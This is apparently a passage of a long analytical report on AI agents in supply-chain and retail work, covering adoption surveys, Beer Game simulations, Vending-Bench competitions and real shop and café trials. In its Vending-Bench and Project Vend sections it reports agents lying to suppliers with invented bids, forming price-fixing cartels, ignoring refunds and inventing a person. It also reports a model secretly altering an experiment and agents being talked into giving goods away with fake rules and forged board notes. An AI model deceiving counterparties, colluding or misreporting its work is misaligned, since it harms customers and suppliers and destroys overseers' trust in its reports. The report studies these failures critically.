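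The survey asked to what extent respondents' organisations were using AI agents in each business function. It defined agents as AI systems that can plan a task with several steps and carry it out in the real world by themselves. The results depend heavily on which stage of use, and which respondents, a reader picks:

| Reported use of AI agents, 2026 | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least experimenting | Organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | 73% |
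| Scaling in at least one function | Organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | 40% |
| Scaling in at least one function | Smaller organisations | 22% |
| Scaling across the organisation | All | about 20% |
| Scaling in supply chain and inventory management | All | about 5% |

The trend also depends on the measure. Among large organisations, the share at least experimenting with agents rose only from 70% to 73% in a year, while the share scaling them rose from 27% to 40%. The previous year's report, *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), led with the broadest figure, that 62% of all respondents' organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

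The 5% for supply chains probably understates use among companies that move goods, because the figure also covers banks, insurers and software firms. Tinkoff and colleagues report that advanced manufacturers, such as car and aerospace companies, use agents most often in supply chain work and manufacturing. But only 105 respondents came from advanced manufacturing and 61 from travel and logistics, where one person's answer moves the result by 1.6 percentage points.

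Deloitte cites a much higher number from an April 2025 IBM study, in which more than half of the supply chain executives surveyed reported deploying agents to automate workflows. Deloitte doesn't give the sample size or the exact question. Both surveys can be right, because IBM asked supply chain executives about "deploying", and a company can deploy an agent in one warehouse without scaling it. IBM sells AI software and consulting, and executives may also call older automation an agent when a survey asks about agents.

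Neither number shows how many companies let agents act without approval. McKinsey's definition is based on what the system can do, so it includes companies whose agents place orders without human review as well as companies whose agents could do so but send every order to a planner for approval.

Forecasts of spending have a similar weakness, because a company can buy software with agentic capabilities and leave them switched off. Gieger and Metzger cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that spending on supply chain software with such capabilities will grow from less than $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion by 2030.

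Respondents to the McKinsey survey most often expected AI to reduce staff in service operations and supply chain management in the coming year. Their expectations for the previous year were too high, so the actual cuts may be smaller. But if a company removes the people who see that a shelf is empty or know that a supplier is unreliable, its agents lose a check on false records that no survey measures.

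### How much autonomy to grant

Gieger and Metzger argue that autonomous agents would reduce delays in responding to disruptions. Many companies already have software that detects a disruption, but people then have to interpret the warning and act across systems that don't share data. An agent with access to all these systems could check stock, recalculate the production schedule, find another supplier and start the purchase. They cite McKinsey's estimate that agents could raise supply chain productivity by 20–50% and cut the cost of goods sold by 4–7%, but their article reports no measured results from companies that have tried this.

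They want companies to decide in advance when an agent can act on its own and when it needs approval, and to keep records of its decisions. They also warn that companies with similar data and software could all turn to the same supplier or trucks at once. This would make a false report of a port closure more harmful, because hundreds of agents might bid for the same trucks before anyone called the port.

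Their plan for extending an agent's autonomy is to have people validate its proposals at first, store those decisions and let the agent do more as its accuracy improves. Suppose planners approve 990 of an agent's first 1,000 orders, so the company learns that they agree with it 99% of the time. If 50 of the approved orders relied on wrong stock records that the planners also trusted, the stored decisions would not show it, and the agent may earn more freedom partly because of unnoticed mistakes. Checking the stock records behind a random sample of orders against the shelves would reveal such errors.

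Some practitioners are more cautious. Josh Medow, chief executive of the medical shipper Mercury, told TechTarget that his company had "really limited" what its AI tools may do. He doesn't expect to use AI autonomously where a decision involves many parties. He gave the example of a delayed flight for a shipment from Boston to London. Someone may need to find another carrier, weigh the options for the customer, update the customs broker and notify the recipient. Any of these people may have information the system lacks, such as whether the recipient can accept a delivery at night.

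Brad Forester of the logistics consultancy JBF said mistakes matter because a late delivery can leave shelves empty and bring contractual penalties. Chris Burchett of the software vendor Blue Yonder said that software can already plan truck loads and routes reliably, but acknowledged that agents struggle when conditions differ from what their designers expected.

David Vallejo of SAP sees a different obstacle. He thinks the technology is probably more mature than customers' willingness to trust it, and that agents can earn trust by explaining their reasoning and citing sources. Citations would help with stale data, because a planner could see that an agent had used last month's price list. They would help less with phantom stock, because the agent would be citing a current inventory record that was wrong.

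Gael De Martelaere, Hexion's chief procurement officer, didn't trust AI two years ago but now thinks companies that wait until it is fully vetted will fall behind. He also worries that AI tools increasingly rely on data that other AI tools generate, and said he doesn't know how to trust the output in that case.

I find the cautious view more persuasive for irreversible decisions, such as releasing cargo or leaving medicine without refrigeration. Mercury's restrictions at least respond to a failure at the company, where outdated files misled its first chatbot. For low-stakes, reversible decisions, such as changing a pickup time, waiting for human approval may do more harm than the occasional error. Foley & Lardner's advice is compatible with both views. It recommends limits on value, quantity and route changes, above which the agent has to ask a person. The clearest examples of agents with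 wider freedom are experiments, such as the shop and café run by agents from the AI testing company Andon Labs.

### Why nobody knows how often agents act on false data

The figures companies publish measure other things. C.H. Robinson analysed truck shipments from January 2024 to January 2026 and found that those with AI-handled orders and appointments got to market 11% faster on average, with 7% better on-time pickups. This is a correlation, and simpler shipments may have been more likely to go through the agents. The company also reported 42% fewer unnecessary return trips after missed pickups. That figure comes closest to counting needless physical actions, but it covers trips the system helped prevent, not trips an agent ordered because of a false report.

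McKinsey asked respondents which AI risks their organisations were working to mitigate, and the list included inaccuracy, unauthorised actions and physical safety. A company may work on inaccuracy because it has had many errors, or because a careful manager wants to prevent them before any occur. Foley & Lardner gives hypothetical examples, including one in which an agent mistakes late data for a late shipment and pays for unnecessary air freight. This is plausible, but a hypothetical example can't show how often such mistakes happen.

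Managers couldn't say accurately how often records are false, even if a survey asked them directly, because they know only about the errors that someone discovered. A company that never checks its shelves may report fewer false records than one that counts its stock every week. Companies selling the service have little reason to publish their error rates, even when they know them.

A company could measure the rate by recording which claims each agent relied on and sending people to check a random sample. If 0.5% of actions rest on false claims, 1,000 checks would find about five such actions, and the company could estimate the true rate at roughly 0.2% to 1.2%. At $20 a check, this would cost $20,000. The company would need to spread the checks over several months, because a faulty data feed might cause all its errors within a few hours. It would also need to check cases where the agent did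 nothing, such as a shop where it ordered no more stock because the record showed eight packs.

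## Simulation experiments with agents that order goods and run businesses

In a simulation, researchers know the true stock and demand, so they can check every order and message against the facts. They can also replay the same months to see whether an agent decides differently the second time, which no company can do with its own history. Some of these experiments give agents accurate records and study how they order. Others put agents in charge of a business and study what they tell suppliers, customers and rivals.

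### The Beer Game

The Beer Game is a management exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next company up the chain, and the factory decides how much to brew.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four jobs to AI agents. In their version, a case in stock costs 50 cents a week and a case owed to a customer costs $1 a week. An order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive. The players' shared goal is to keep the total cost low, but they can't communicate, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

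Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. This one change can unbalance the whole supply chain, a problem known as the bullwhip effect. Suppose the retailer reacts by ordering 16 cases. Nothing extra arrives the following week because the beer is still on its way, so a player who forgets the first order may place another of the same size. The wholesaler, who is used to orders of four, sees 16 twice in a row and orders 30 from the distributor. A few weeks later the retailer has more beer than it can sell and stops ordering, which leaves the wholesaler with a warehouse full of unwanted beer.

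All the stock records in the game are correct. Problems arise when a player infers too much from an order. The shop's orders are the wholesaler's only evidence about customers, so two orders for 16 cases look like a surge in demand, and the wholesaler can't call the shop to ask.

### Thirty runs of the same 25 weeks

Each week, the software told every agent its stock, its unfilled orders, the order it had just received, and its own last order and delivery, and the agent replied with a number. Long and colleagues ran the 25-week game 30 times with each of three AI models. They compared these runs with games that teams of Georgia Tech students had played over the previous few years.

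| 25-week game | Mean cost | Worst run | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Students (six teams) | $6,239 | $14,755 | about 90% |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it shows how much costs vary from run to run relative to their average. The paper's text gives a range of 26% to 45% for the three models, but its table lists 52% for Llama 4 Maverick. The paper also gives the students' mean as $6,739, but the six results it lists average $6,239. The students' coefficient of variation above comes from those six results.

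Qwen-3 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best. Its mean cost works out at about $16 per company per week, equal to the cost of storing 32 unneeded cases. In its worst run, the figure was $28.

Long and colleagues' headline result is that agents can cut costs by up to 80% compared with human teams. In the 20-week games behind this figure, student teams had a mean cost of $3,207 and the best set of agents averaged $652. A few student teams with very high costs raised the students' mean, which makes the agents look better than they were. The median student team spent $1,735, less than the $2,142 that GPT-5 mini averaged without extra help. This comparison is rough because the agents' averages also include bad runs, but it suggests that GPT-5 mini was no better than an ordinary student team. The small Qwen model easily beat the median team. It is unclear which Qwen model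 this was, because it is listed as Qwen-3 4B in the main text and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in the appendix.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Long and colleagues reworded the goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of the costs of unfilled orders and of stock. This cut costs by 44% for the older GPT-4o mini. The results in their appendix show that costs rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and by 70% for the small Qwen model, although they call the effect on more advanced models negligible. A company that edits one sentence of an agent's instructions would be wise to test the agent again.

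More information didn't always help either. When the agents learned what customers had bought that week, costs fell by between 7% and 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of how much it varied helped GPT-4o mini further, but the more advanced models did worse with these additions than with the current week's demand alone.

### The same agent, different orders

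The 30 runs had the same customers, the same instructions and the same starting stock, and the agents still placed different orders. The differences grew from company to company up the chain. Long and colleagues call this growth agent bullwhip, and they measure it for a given week by comparing neighbouring companies:

agent bullwhip ratio = variance of a company's order across runs ÷ variance of its customer's order across runs

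A ratio above 1 means that the differences between runs grew on the way up. Here is an invented example with three runs:

| Order in week 15 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Variance across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Wholesaler | 6 | 8 | 10 | 2.67 |
| Distributor | 2 | 8 | 14 | 24 |

The ratio is 4 for the wholesaler and 9 for the distributor, so the variance grows 36-fold in two steps. All three companies order eight cases on average, so a manager who looked only at averages would see nothing wrong. The ordinary bullwhip effect instead compares how much each company's orders vary from week to week within a single run.

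In Long and colleagues' runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders differed little between runs, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. Each company's orders also varied more between runs as the game went on, so practice within the game didn't make the agents steadier. If an agent orders two cases too many in week 3, it has a different stock level in week 6 and makes a different decision.

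This happens even without the jump from four to eight cases. When Long and colleagues kept demand at four cases a week for the whole game, the orders still drifted apart, and the drift was again larger further up the chain.

A simplified mathematical model in the same paper helps explain why. Each company forecasts demand from its customer's past orders and tries to keep a certain number of weeks' worth of beer in stock or on order. The agent's inconsistency enters as a random error in that target. If θ is the number of weeks and λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest order, each step up the chain multiplies the variance by an average of at least

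Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

With three weeks of stock and a weight of 0.2, Γ is 2.6. Every company also adds its own errors, and if those are equally large everywhere, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 28 times that of the retailer's. The model allows negative orders, which the game does not, so the exact figure matters less than the increase in variance from retailer to factory.

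### Why voting didn't help

A common remedy for an inconsistent AI model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 answers for each order and then with 100. The orders differed between runs about as much as before, and taking the median instead gave similar results.

The researchers conclude that the model lacks a sound ordering rule. For example, it overreacts to unfilled orders or ignores beer already on its way. Taking a majority vote over 100 answers won't correct a mistake that 70 of them share.

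This explains high costs better than it explains differences between runs, because an agent that consistently followed a bad rule would produce the same bad result 30 times. Some randomness must remain after the vote, perhaps because two answers are almost equally popular and a few samples decide between them. The mathematical model explains how this randomness could still produce different results, since voting may shrink each error but the supply chain multiplies what remains.

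A company that runs several copies of an agent and acts on a report only when they agree may still miss mistakes, because copies of one model tend to share its habits. Similarly, three reporters who rely on the same driver's faulty scan will all repeat his error.

### Budget caps

The simplest remedy that worked was a guardrail that gave each agent a fixed budget, so it couldn't order more than it could pay for. In the 20-week games, this cut mean costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 3% for the small Qwen model. It helped Qwen-3 4B more in the 25-week game, where mean cost fell by 22%, the cost of the worst run fell by 45%, and the coefficient of variation dropped from 26% to 12%.

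The cap works because most of the damage comes from huge orders that agents place when they run short. It stops an agent from ordering 200 cases, but doesn't make the agent any better at judging demand.

Long and colleagues set the limit at twice what customers would buy over the whole game. With the standard pattern, customers buy 184 cases in 25 weeks, so the limit would be about 368 cases. A real company doesn't know next year's demand, so it would have to set the limit from a forecast. If demand then tripled, the limit would block orders the company needs. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the limit difficult to choose.

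A budget cap also works in only one direction. An agent that orders nothing because of phantom stock never reaches its limit.

### Training the agents together and apart

Long and colleagues also trained Qwen-3 4B on the game itself, using a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model plays a group of practice games, and training makes the decisions from the cheaper games more likely and those from the more expensive games less likely. The version that worked best scored each order by the costs that the same company ran up from that week to the end of the game. Counting later costs matters because beer ordered in week 5 doesn't arrive until week 8.

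The mean cost fell from $1,585 to $952, and the highest cost in 30 runs fell from $2,847 to $1,353. The coefficient of variation halved to 13%, and no agent ordered 100 cases or more in any week, even without a budget cap. The model hadn't just memorised the test, because customer demand in training was random, with averages of between five and 20 cases a week, while the final test used the standard jump from four to eight. But Long and colleagues describe no variation in delivery times during training, so it is unclear how the trained agents would perform if a port strike delayed deliveries.

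The trained model and the budget cap produced almost the same relative steadiness. The trained model had a much lower mean cost, but the cap required no training. Adding the cap to the trained model brought only a small further gain.

All four agents in this successful version were copies of one model that had learned from all four positions. In real supply chains, a retailer and a factory are usually separate firms that don't share their costs. Long and colleagues therefore trained a separate model for each of the four companies on that company's own costs. These agents did worse on average than the model with no training and still placed some extreme orders late in the game.

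The paper's explanation is that each agent learned to improve its own result at the expense of the chain. For example, a wholesaler's agent might learn to order extra beer to guard against shortages, which makes the distributor's work harder. But the best shared model also learned from each company's own costs. It also had experience of all four positions, which may matter more than which costs the training counts. If so, rival firms might get some of the benefit without showing one another their accounts, by buying agents from a vendor who has trained one model on every position. Long and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

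### Are people any steadier?

Costs varied more among the students in Long and colleagues' data than among the agents. Six student teams had costs between $1,583 and $14,755 over 25 weeks, and a seventh had costs of almost $80,000. But the students' results came from different teams, while the agents' results came from repeated runs of the same model. A company knows the habits of an experienced buyer it employs, but it can't know in advance which of the model's 30 runs the next one will resemble.

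*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found AI agents steadier than people in the Beer Game. The researchers ran 20-week games with models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, repeating each set-up 32 times, with weekly demand varying at random between zero and eight cases. The agents still produced a clear bullwhip effect, with the variance of orders rising by 74% to 82% along the chain. The human results used for comparison came from two American universities.

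| Variance of orders, no shared information | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| People, two groups | 1,148 and 8,434 | 31 and 20 |
| AI agents, four set-ups | 29 to 58 | 12 to 23 |

People in one group look hundreds of times more erratic than the agents when compared by mean, because most people order sensibly but a few place enormous orders. The gap between medians is small, and the agents with the highest median were slightly more erratic than one of the human groups. The agents' main advantage was having fewer disasters, which matters a lot to a factory.

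The two papers seem to disagree because they measure different things. Jiang and colleagues mostly measure how much orders vary within a game, while Long and colleagues measure whether the same agent acts consistently. An agent can place smaller orders than a student who panics and still be hard to predict. The papers do conflict on the effect of sharing information. Jiang and colleagues found that the variance of orders fell in all four set-ups when agents could see stock levels and unfilled orders along the chain, but Long and colleagues found that sharing stock levels often made the bullwhip effect worse. The studies used different models and demand patterns, and neither paper shows which difference explains the conflicting results.

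Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, give another reason to be careful with such comparisons. They replaced people with older AI models in nine published experiments on business decisions, including one on the Beer Game. The models usually reproduced each experiment's main finding, but their answers often lacked the spread and extremes of human answers. A company that tests its ordering agent with simulated staff or suppliers may therefore never see the panic orders that would cause trouble in practice.

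Another of the nine experiments deals directly with unverified claims. A manufacturer has a private sales forecast and can send any message about it to a supplier, who then decides how much capacity to build. People's messages contained some truth and suppliers gave them some weight, although standard theory predicts that the supplier will ignore the message because the manufacturer gains from exaggerating. An agent in the Beer Game can't send such a message, so researchers need a richer simulation to study what agents say.

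### Vending-Bench

Vending-Bench 2 is a simulated vending-machine business that the AI testing company Andon Labs designed. An agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to earn as much as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock, sets prices and answers customers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that each model's score is its average over five runs, and that this version added dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

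Some models fail because they are too trusting. Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving the order details, and the supplier had gone out of business. The model also paid $2.40 per can of soda and $6 per energy drink. Andon Labs thought it trusted its suppliers too much in general.

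Here an agent acted on an unchecked claim, and the simulation treated the payment as final. The agent could have first asked for written order details, which a closed supplier would presumably not have sent, or placed a small trial order. Either step would have taken a few simulated days, a minor delay if the machine still had stock.

Newer models are harder to deceive, but they are also more willing to deceive others. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged just over $8,000. Claude World reports that the model got a 40% discount from one supplier by telling him it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from him. In fact, it had also bought from his competitors, and it placed only one more order with him.

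Claude Opus 5 raised the record to $11,182 in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model invented rival bids while negotiating with suppliers. A supplier can't easily check such a bid, because real competitors keep their quotes private. The false bid also stays in the email archive, so anyone who later uses the archive to estimate market prices, including another agent, would find a price nobody had offered.

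### Competing agents

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In the July round, Claude Opus 5 played against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but saw only human names. They could complain to the management, which never acted on complaints but always sent the same reply, that it "may or may not" act on the report.

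Reports conflict on the result. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both give Opus 5's balance in the competition as $11,182. TechFeed says that figure comes from the single-agent version and that Sol won the Arena with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechFeed is probably right, because TechRepublic also says that Sol won.

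The agents made deals to keep prices up and then broke them. TechRepublic counts 11 broken truces for Opus 5, two for Sol and one for Kimi. Many of these deals would be illegal between real companies, and customers gain when a price-fixing deal collapses. The broken truces are more worrying as a sign that agents may not keep other promises. A hospital could lose a pallet that a supplier's agent had promised to hold until Tuesday if the agent got a better offer.

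Refunds show the effect of incentives most clearly. Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 and Sol refunded $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because it saw no clear penalty. A supplier in the inspection game reasons the same way when the penalty is zero, because cheating is then profitable however often someone checks. A real operator would face a harder choice, because some complaints are false and she can't see whether a customer's can really got stuck.

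Anthropic's Fable 5, which Andon Labs tested in June, behaved similarly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had a lower price, as a negotiating tactic. In an Arena test against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With only 12 runs each, two models equally likely to form cartels would differ by at least this much about one time in ten.

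Comparing scores across models can't show whether dishonesty increases profit, because the models differ in many other ways, such as how well they plan. The results are also mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as less deceptive than earlier Claude models and also less profitable, but Sol paid far more in refunds than Opus 5 and still won the Arena. A better test would take one model, forbid false statements in half of the runs and compare the balances.

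The published accounts also contain little information about how common the lies are. They include counts of broken truces and refunds, but only examples of invented bids. The frequency matters because one false bid in 20 negotiations would call for quite different precautions than one in every negotiation.

### Reporting work as done

When an agent writes "I have paid the invoice", the recipient may send the goods. Such a report may be false, but searches found no 2026 study that measures how often agents report unfinished work as done.

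The nearest figure comes from Li and colleagues' simulation, in which agents made 207 false claims about payments and transfers, or about one for every 12 emails. The share of claims that were false must be higher than that if many of the emails were about something else. For example, 207 false claims would be 21% of 1,000 claims about payments and transfers, or about 10% of 2,000.

Anthropic describes one case from a simulated AI laboratory in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment, let it appear successful, and admitted the change only when asked directly.

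Simulations are well suited to measuring false completion reports because their logs record what the agent did. Researchers could check every message that reports a finished task against the log. They could also test remedies. Li and colleagues' agents made false payment claims even though they had access to the bank ledger, but a separate program that compares each claim with the ledger before the email is sent might work better.

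### What the simulations leave out

The Beer Game doesn't include theft, damage or missed scans, so the experiments don't test how agents handle false stock records. An easy way to test this would be to repeat Kang and Gershwin's phantom stock simulation with an AI agent in place of the fixed reorder rule, and see whether the agent recognizes that the stock record may be wrong when sales stop.

The Beer Game also has no dock workers, drivers or other people who could notice a mistake and stop it, so its results may be too pessimistic in that respect. They may be too optimistic in another, because the game has only one product, fixed delivery times and no fraud.

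The instructions in Vending-Bench push agents towards ruthless behaviour. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the agent was told to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes an Arena instruction that threatened to shut down agents that earned too little. Few companies would write such instructions, but many give sales staff and software a single target. An agent might treat a profit target much like these instructions if nobody lists what it may not do.

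The models may also know that the business is not real. Manthorpe writes that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* quotes Fable 5 calling price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before it went ahead with it under another name. According to Vending Times, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told an interviewer that it is unclear whether the models recognise that they are in an experiment.

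This could bias the results either way. A model that believes it is playing a game may treat lying as part of the game, yet be honest with a real supplier. A model that suspects its safety is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers can make the simulated emails more realistic, but the model may still notice that the supplier isn't real. Partly for such reasons, Andon Labs and Anthropic also had an agent run a real shop, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* calls a logical next step after the simulation.

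## Trials with real money, real goods and human staff

Anthropic and Andon Labs opened their first real shop in 2025, in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. It consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent called Claudius, running on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs later had other agents run a shop on a San Francisco street and a café in Stockholm, where their mistakes also affected people who had not agreed to take part.

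### Project Vend

The office trial, Project Vend, exposed outsiders to almost no risk. The agent, Claudius, could search the web and keep notes, but its email tool couldn't send real emails. Its messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent and also restocked the fridge.

Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up their cost and sold them at a loss. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. It announced a plan to end the discount codes, then offered them again within days.

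Claudius also made false statements that could have had practical consequences. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On 31 March 2025, it described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. In a larger company, the employee might have assumed that Sarah worked in another department and sent the goods.

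For the second phase, Anthropic switched to the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. It also gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, an inventory system that showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before giving a quote. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic kept changing the set-up during the trial, so the results can't show how much each change contributed.

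A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic also kept a human check on purchases, since Claudius could not pay for them itself and had to ask a person.

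Claudius still accepted people's claims without evidence. When one employee claimed that everyone in their part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, Claudius announced that a member of staff had been elected to the job. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A stock count would have been a better first step, since it could show whether anything was missing.

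In mid-November 2025, Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the shop in their newsroom for about three weeks. FlowingData quotes the Journal's account of a reporter who told Claudius it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. The rule was fake, but Claudius set all prices to zero when he demanded it stop charging for goods.

Another reporter later produced forged company papers and notes from a fictitious board meeting. According to the notes, the board had suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that both agents accepted the forgery without question, and it puts the losses at more than $1,000. The Journal's headline, reprinted in Climateer Investing's *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine* (2025), puts them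 at "hundreds of dollars".

Cash did not protect against the forgery because it relied on what Claudius passed on. A message to Andon Labs, through a contact chosen before the trial, would have exposed the fake board before the agents gave anything away. Anthropic had invited the reporters to try to break the system, so the test shows that such a trick can work but not how often ordinary customers would attempt one.

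### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a shop on Union Street in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that the lab had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), and by July it ran on Claude Fable 5. It controlled the shop's bank account, purchasing, prices and shifts, and could watch the shop through a security camera. Andon Labs formally employed the staff and ran software that alerted the lab when Luna broke its instructions.

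Luna opened a shop. The agent chose the stock, arranged waste collection and a burglar alarm, commissioned a mural, held about 20 job interviews and hired two people. A post in *On Running a Real Business*, written by Luna under its own name, describes orders for tinned seafood and deals with local artists that no human approved first. The post responds to a reader's request for logs of human and AI decisions, but it doesn't include any.

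A few days before the opening, Luna told NBC News by phone that it had ordered tea from a particular vendor and explained why the tea suited the shop, but the shop doesn't sell tea. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes NBC's account of the email that Luna sent minutes later to correct itself. The error did the reporter no harm, but an employee might have cleared a shelf for the tea. Andon Labs stopped using the voice system for its own communication with Luna because written messages were more reliable.

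Luna then failed to arrange staff for one of the shop's first days. Financial Radars' *AI Agent Opens Store, Forgets to Schedule Staff* says that neither employee had a shift on opening day. The Next Web says the problem came the next day, when Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. In both accounts, the shop depended on someone being free at short notice.

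In the most widely reported failure, Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written, and one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Goryachev, the policy called for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal after further offences. Reports conflict on whether Luna gave any warnings during those shifts.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. According to LobsterBlog, a newsletter summarising TIME magazine's report, Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after a human manager asked a leading question. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Headlines about an AI firing a human therefore exaggerate how much Luna did alone.

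A smaller incident in July has more to do with unverified reports. An employee told Luna that they would be half an hour late, but opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged this as "no issue", although it could have checked still images from the shop's camera. Claw Times relays NBC's report that Luna had tightened the rules on phone use after seeing an employee on the phone. But nothing triggered a camera check at the planned opening time. A fixed rule that raised an alert if the shop was not open by a set time would have caught the delay while customers could still be waiting outside.

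The staff on site also had too little authority. The Next Web reports that two doctors tried to buy mugs in June while Luna was offline. The employee could see the mugs but could not accept payment because nobody had authorised them to. The doctors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken.

After five months, the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 of its budget left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). It had therefore spent about $60,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and etailment puts the AI model's fees at about $20,000, which would leave almost nothing for stock and wages. Andon Labs probably paid some of these costs separately, in which case the shop lost more than its balance suggests.

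### Andon Café

Andon Labs opened its Stockholm café in April 2026, managed by an AI agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini and later on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) gives the starting budget as 300,000 kronor, or about $28,000. An Associated Press report, carried in Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss*, gives it as just over $21,000. The lab told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details by itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. Human baristas made the coffee and took instructions over Slack, and an Andon Labs employee who lived nearby handled the till and technical problems.

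Mona did much of the work of starting a business. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it read the lease, listed tasks in order of priority and hired two baristas. It got permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and set up accounts with bakeries and other wholesalers. It also charged a customer $952 for 300 coffee vouchers to give away, and a start-up $317 to name a pastry after the company for three months.

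Even when an agent succeeds in signing a contract, the commitment can be risky. Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* reports that Mona signed a three-year electricity contract. By the time a reporter visited in June, the café had lost 93.8% of its starting money, though much of the early spending went on one-off costs.

In the first week of stocking the kitchen, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. The supplier had no reason to ask about the café's equipment, so the baristas were the first people who could notice the problem. When they told Mona they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

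Mona placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. Hanna Petersson, on the technical staff at Andon Labs, said this happened because Mona forgets past orders once they drop out of its context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

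A budget cap on each order would not have helped, because every order could be small enough to pass. A better guardrail would show the agent all open orders before each purchase, or hold orders to the same supplier for a day and combine them.

Missed deadlines also caused extra deliveries. Five times, Mona ordered too late from its main wholesaler and had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery service. One order arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. According to Nextgov/FCW, which may be describing the same delivery, the driver arrived on a Sunday with no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. The food could have stayed in the van even if every digital step of the order had succeeded.

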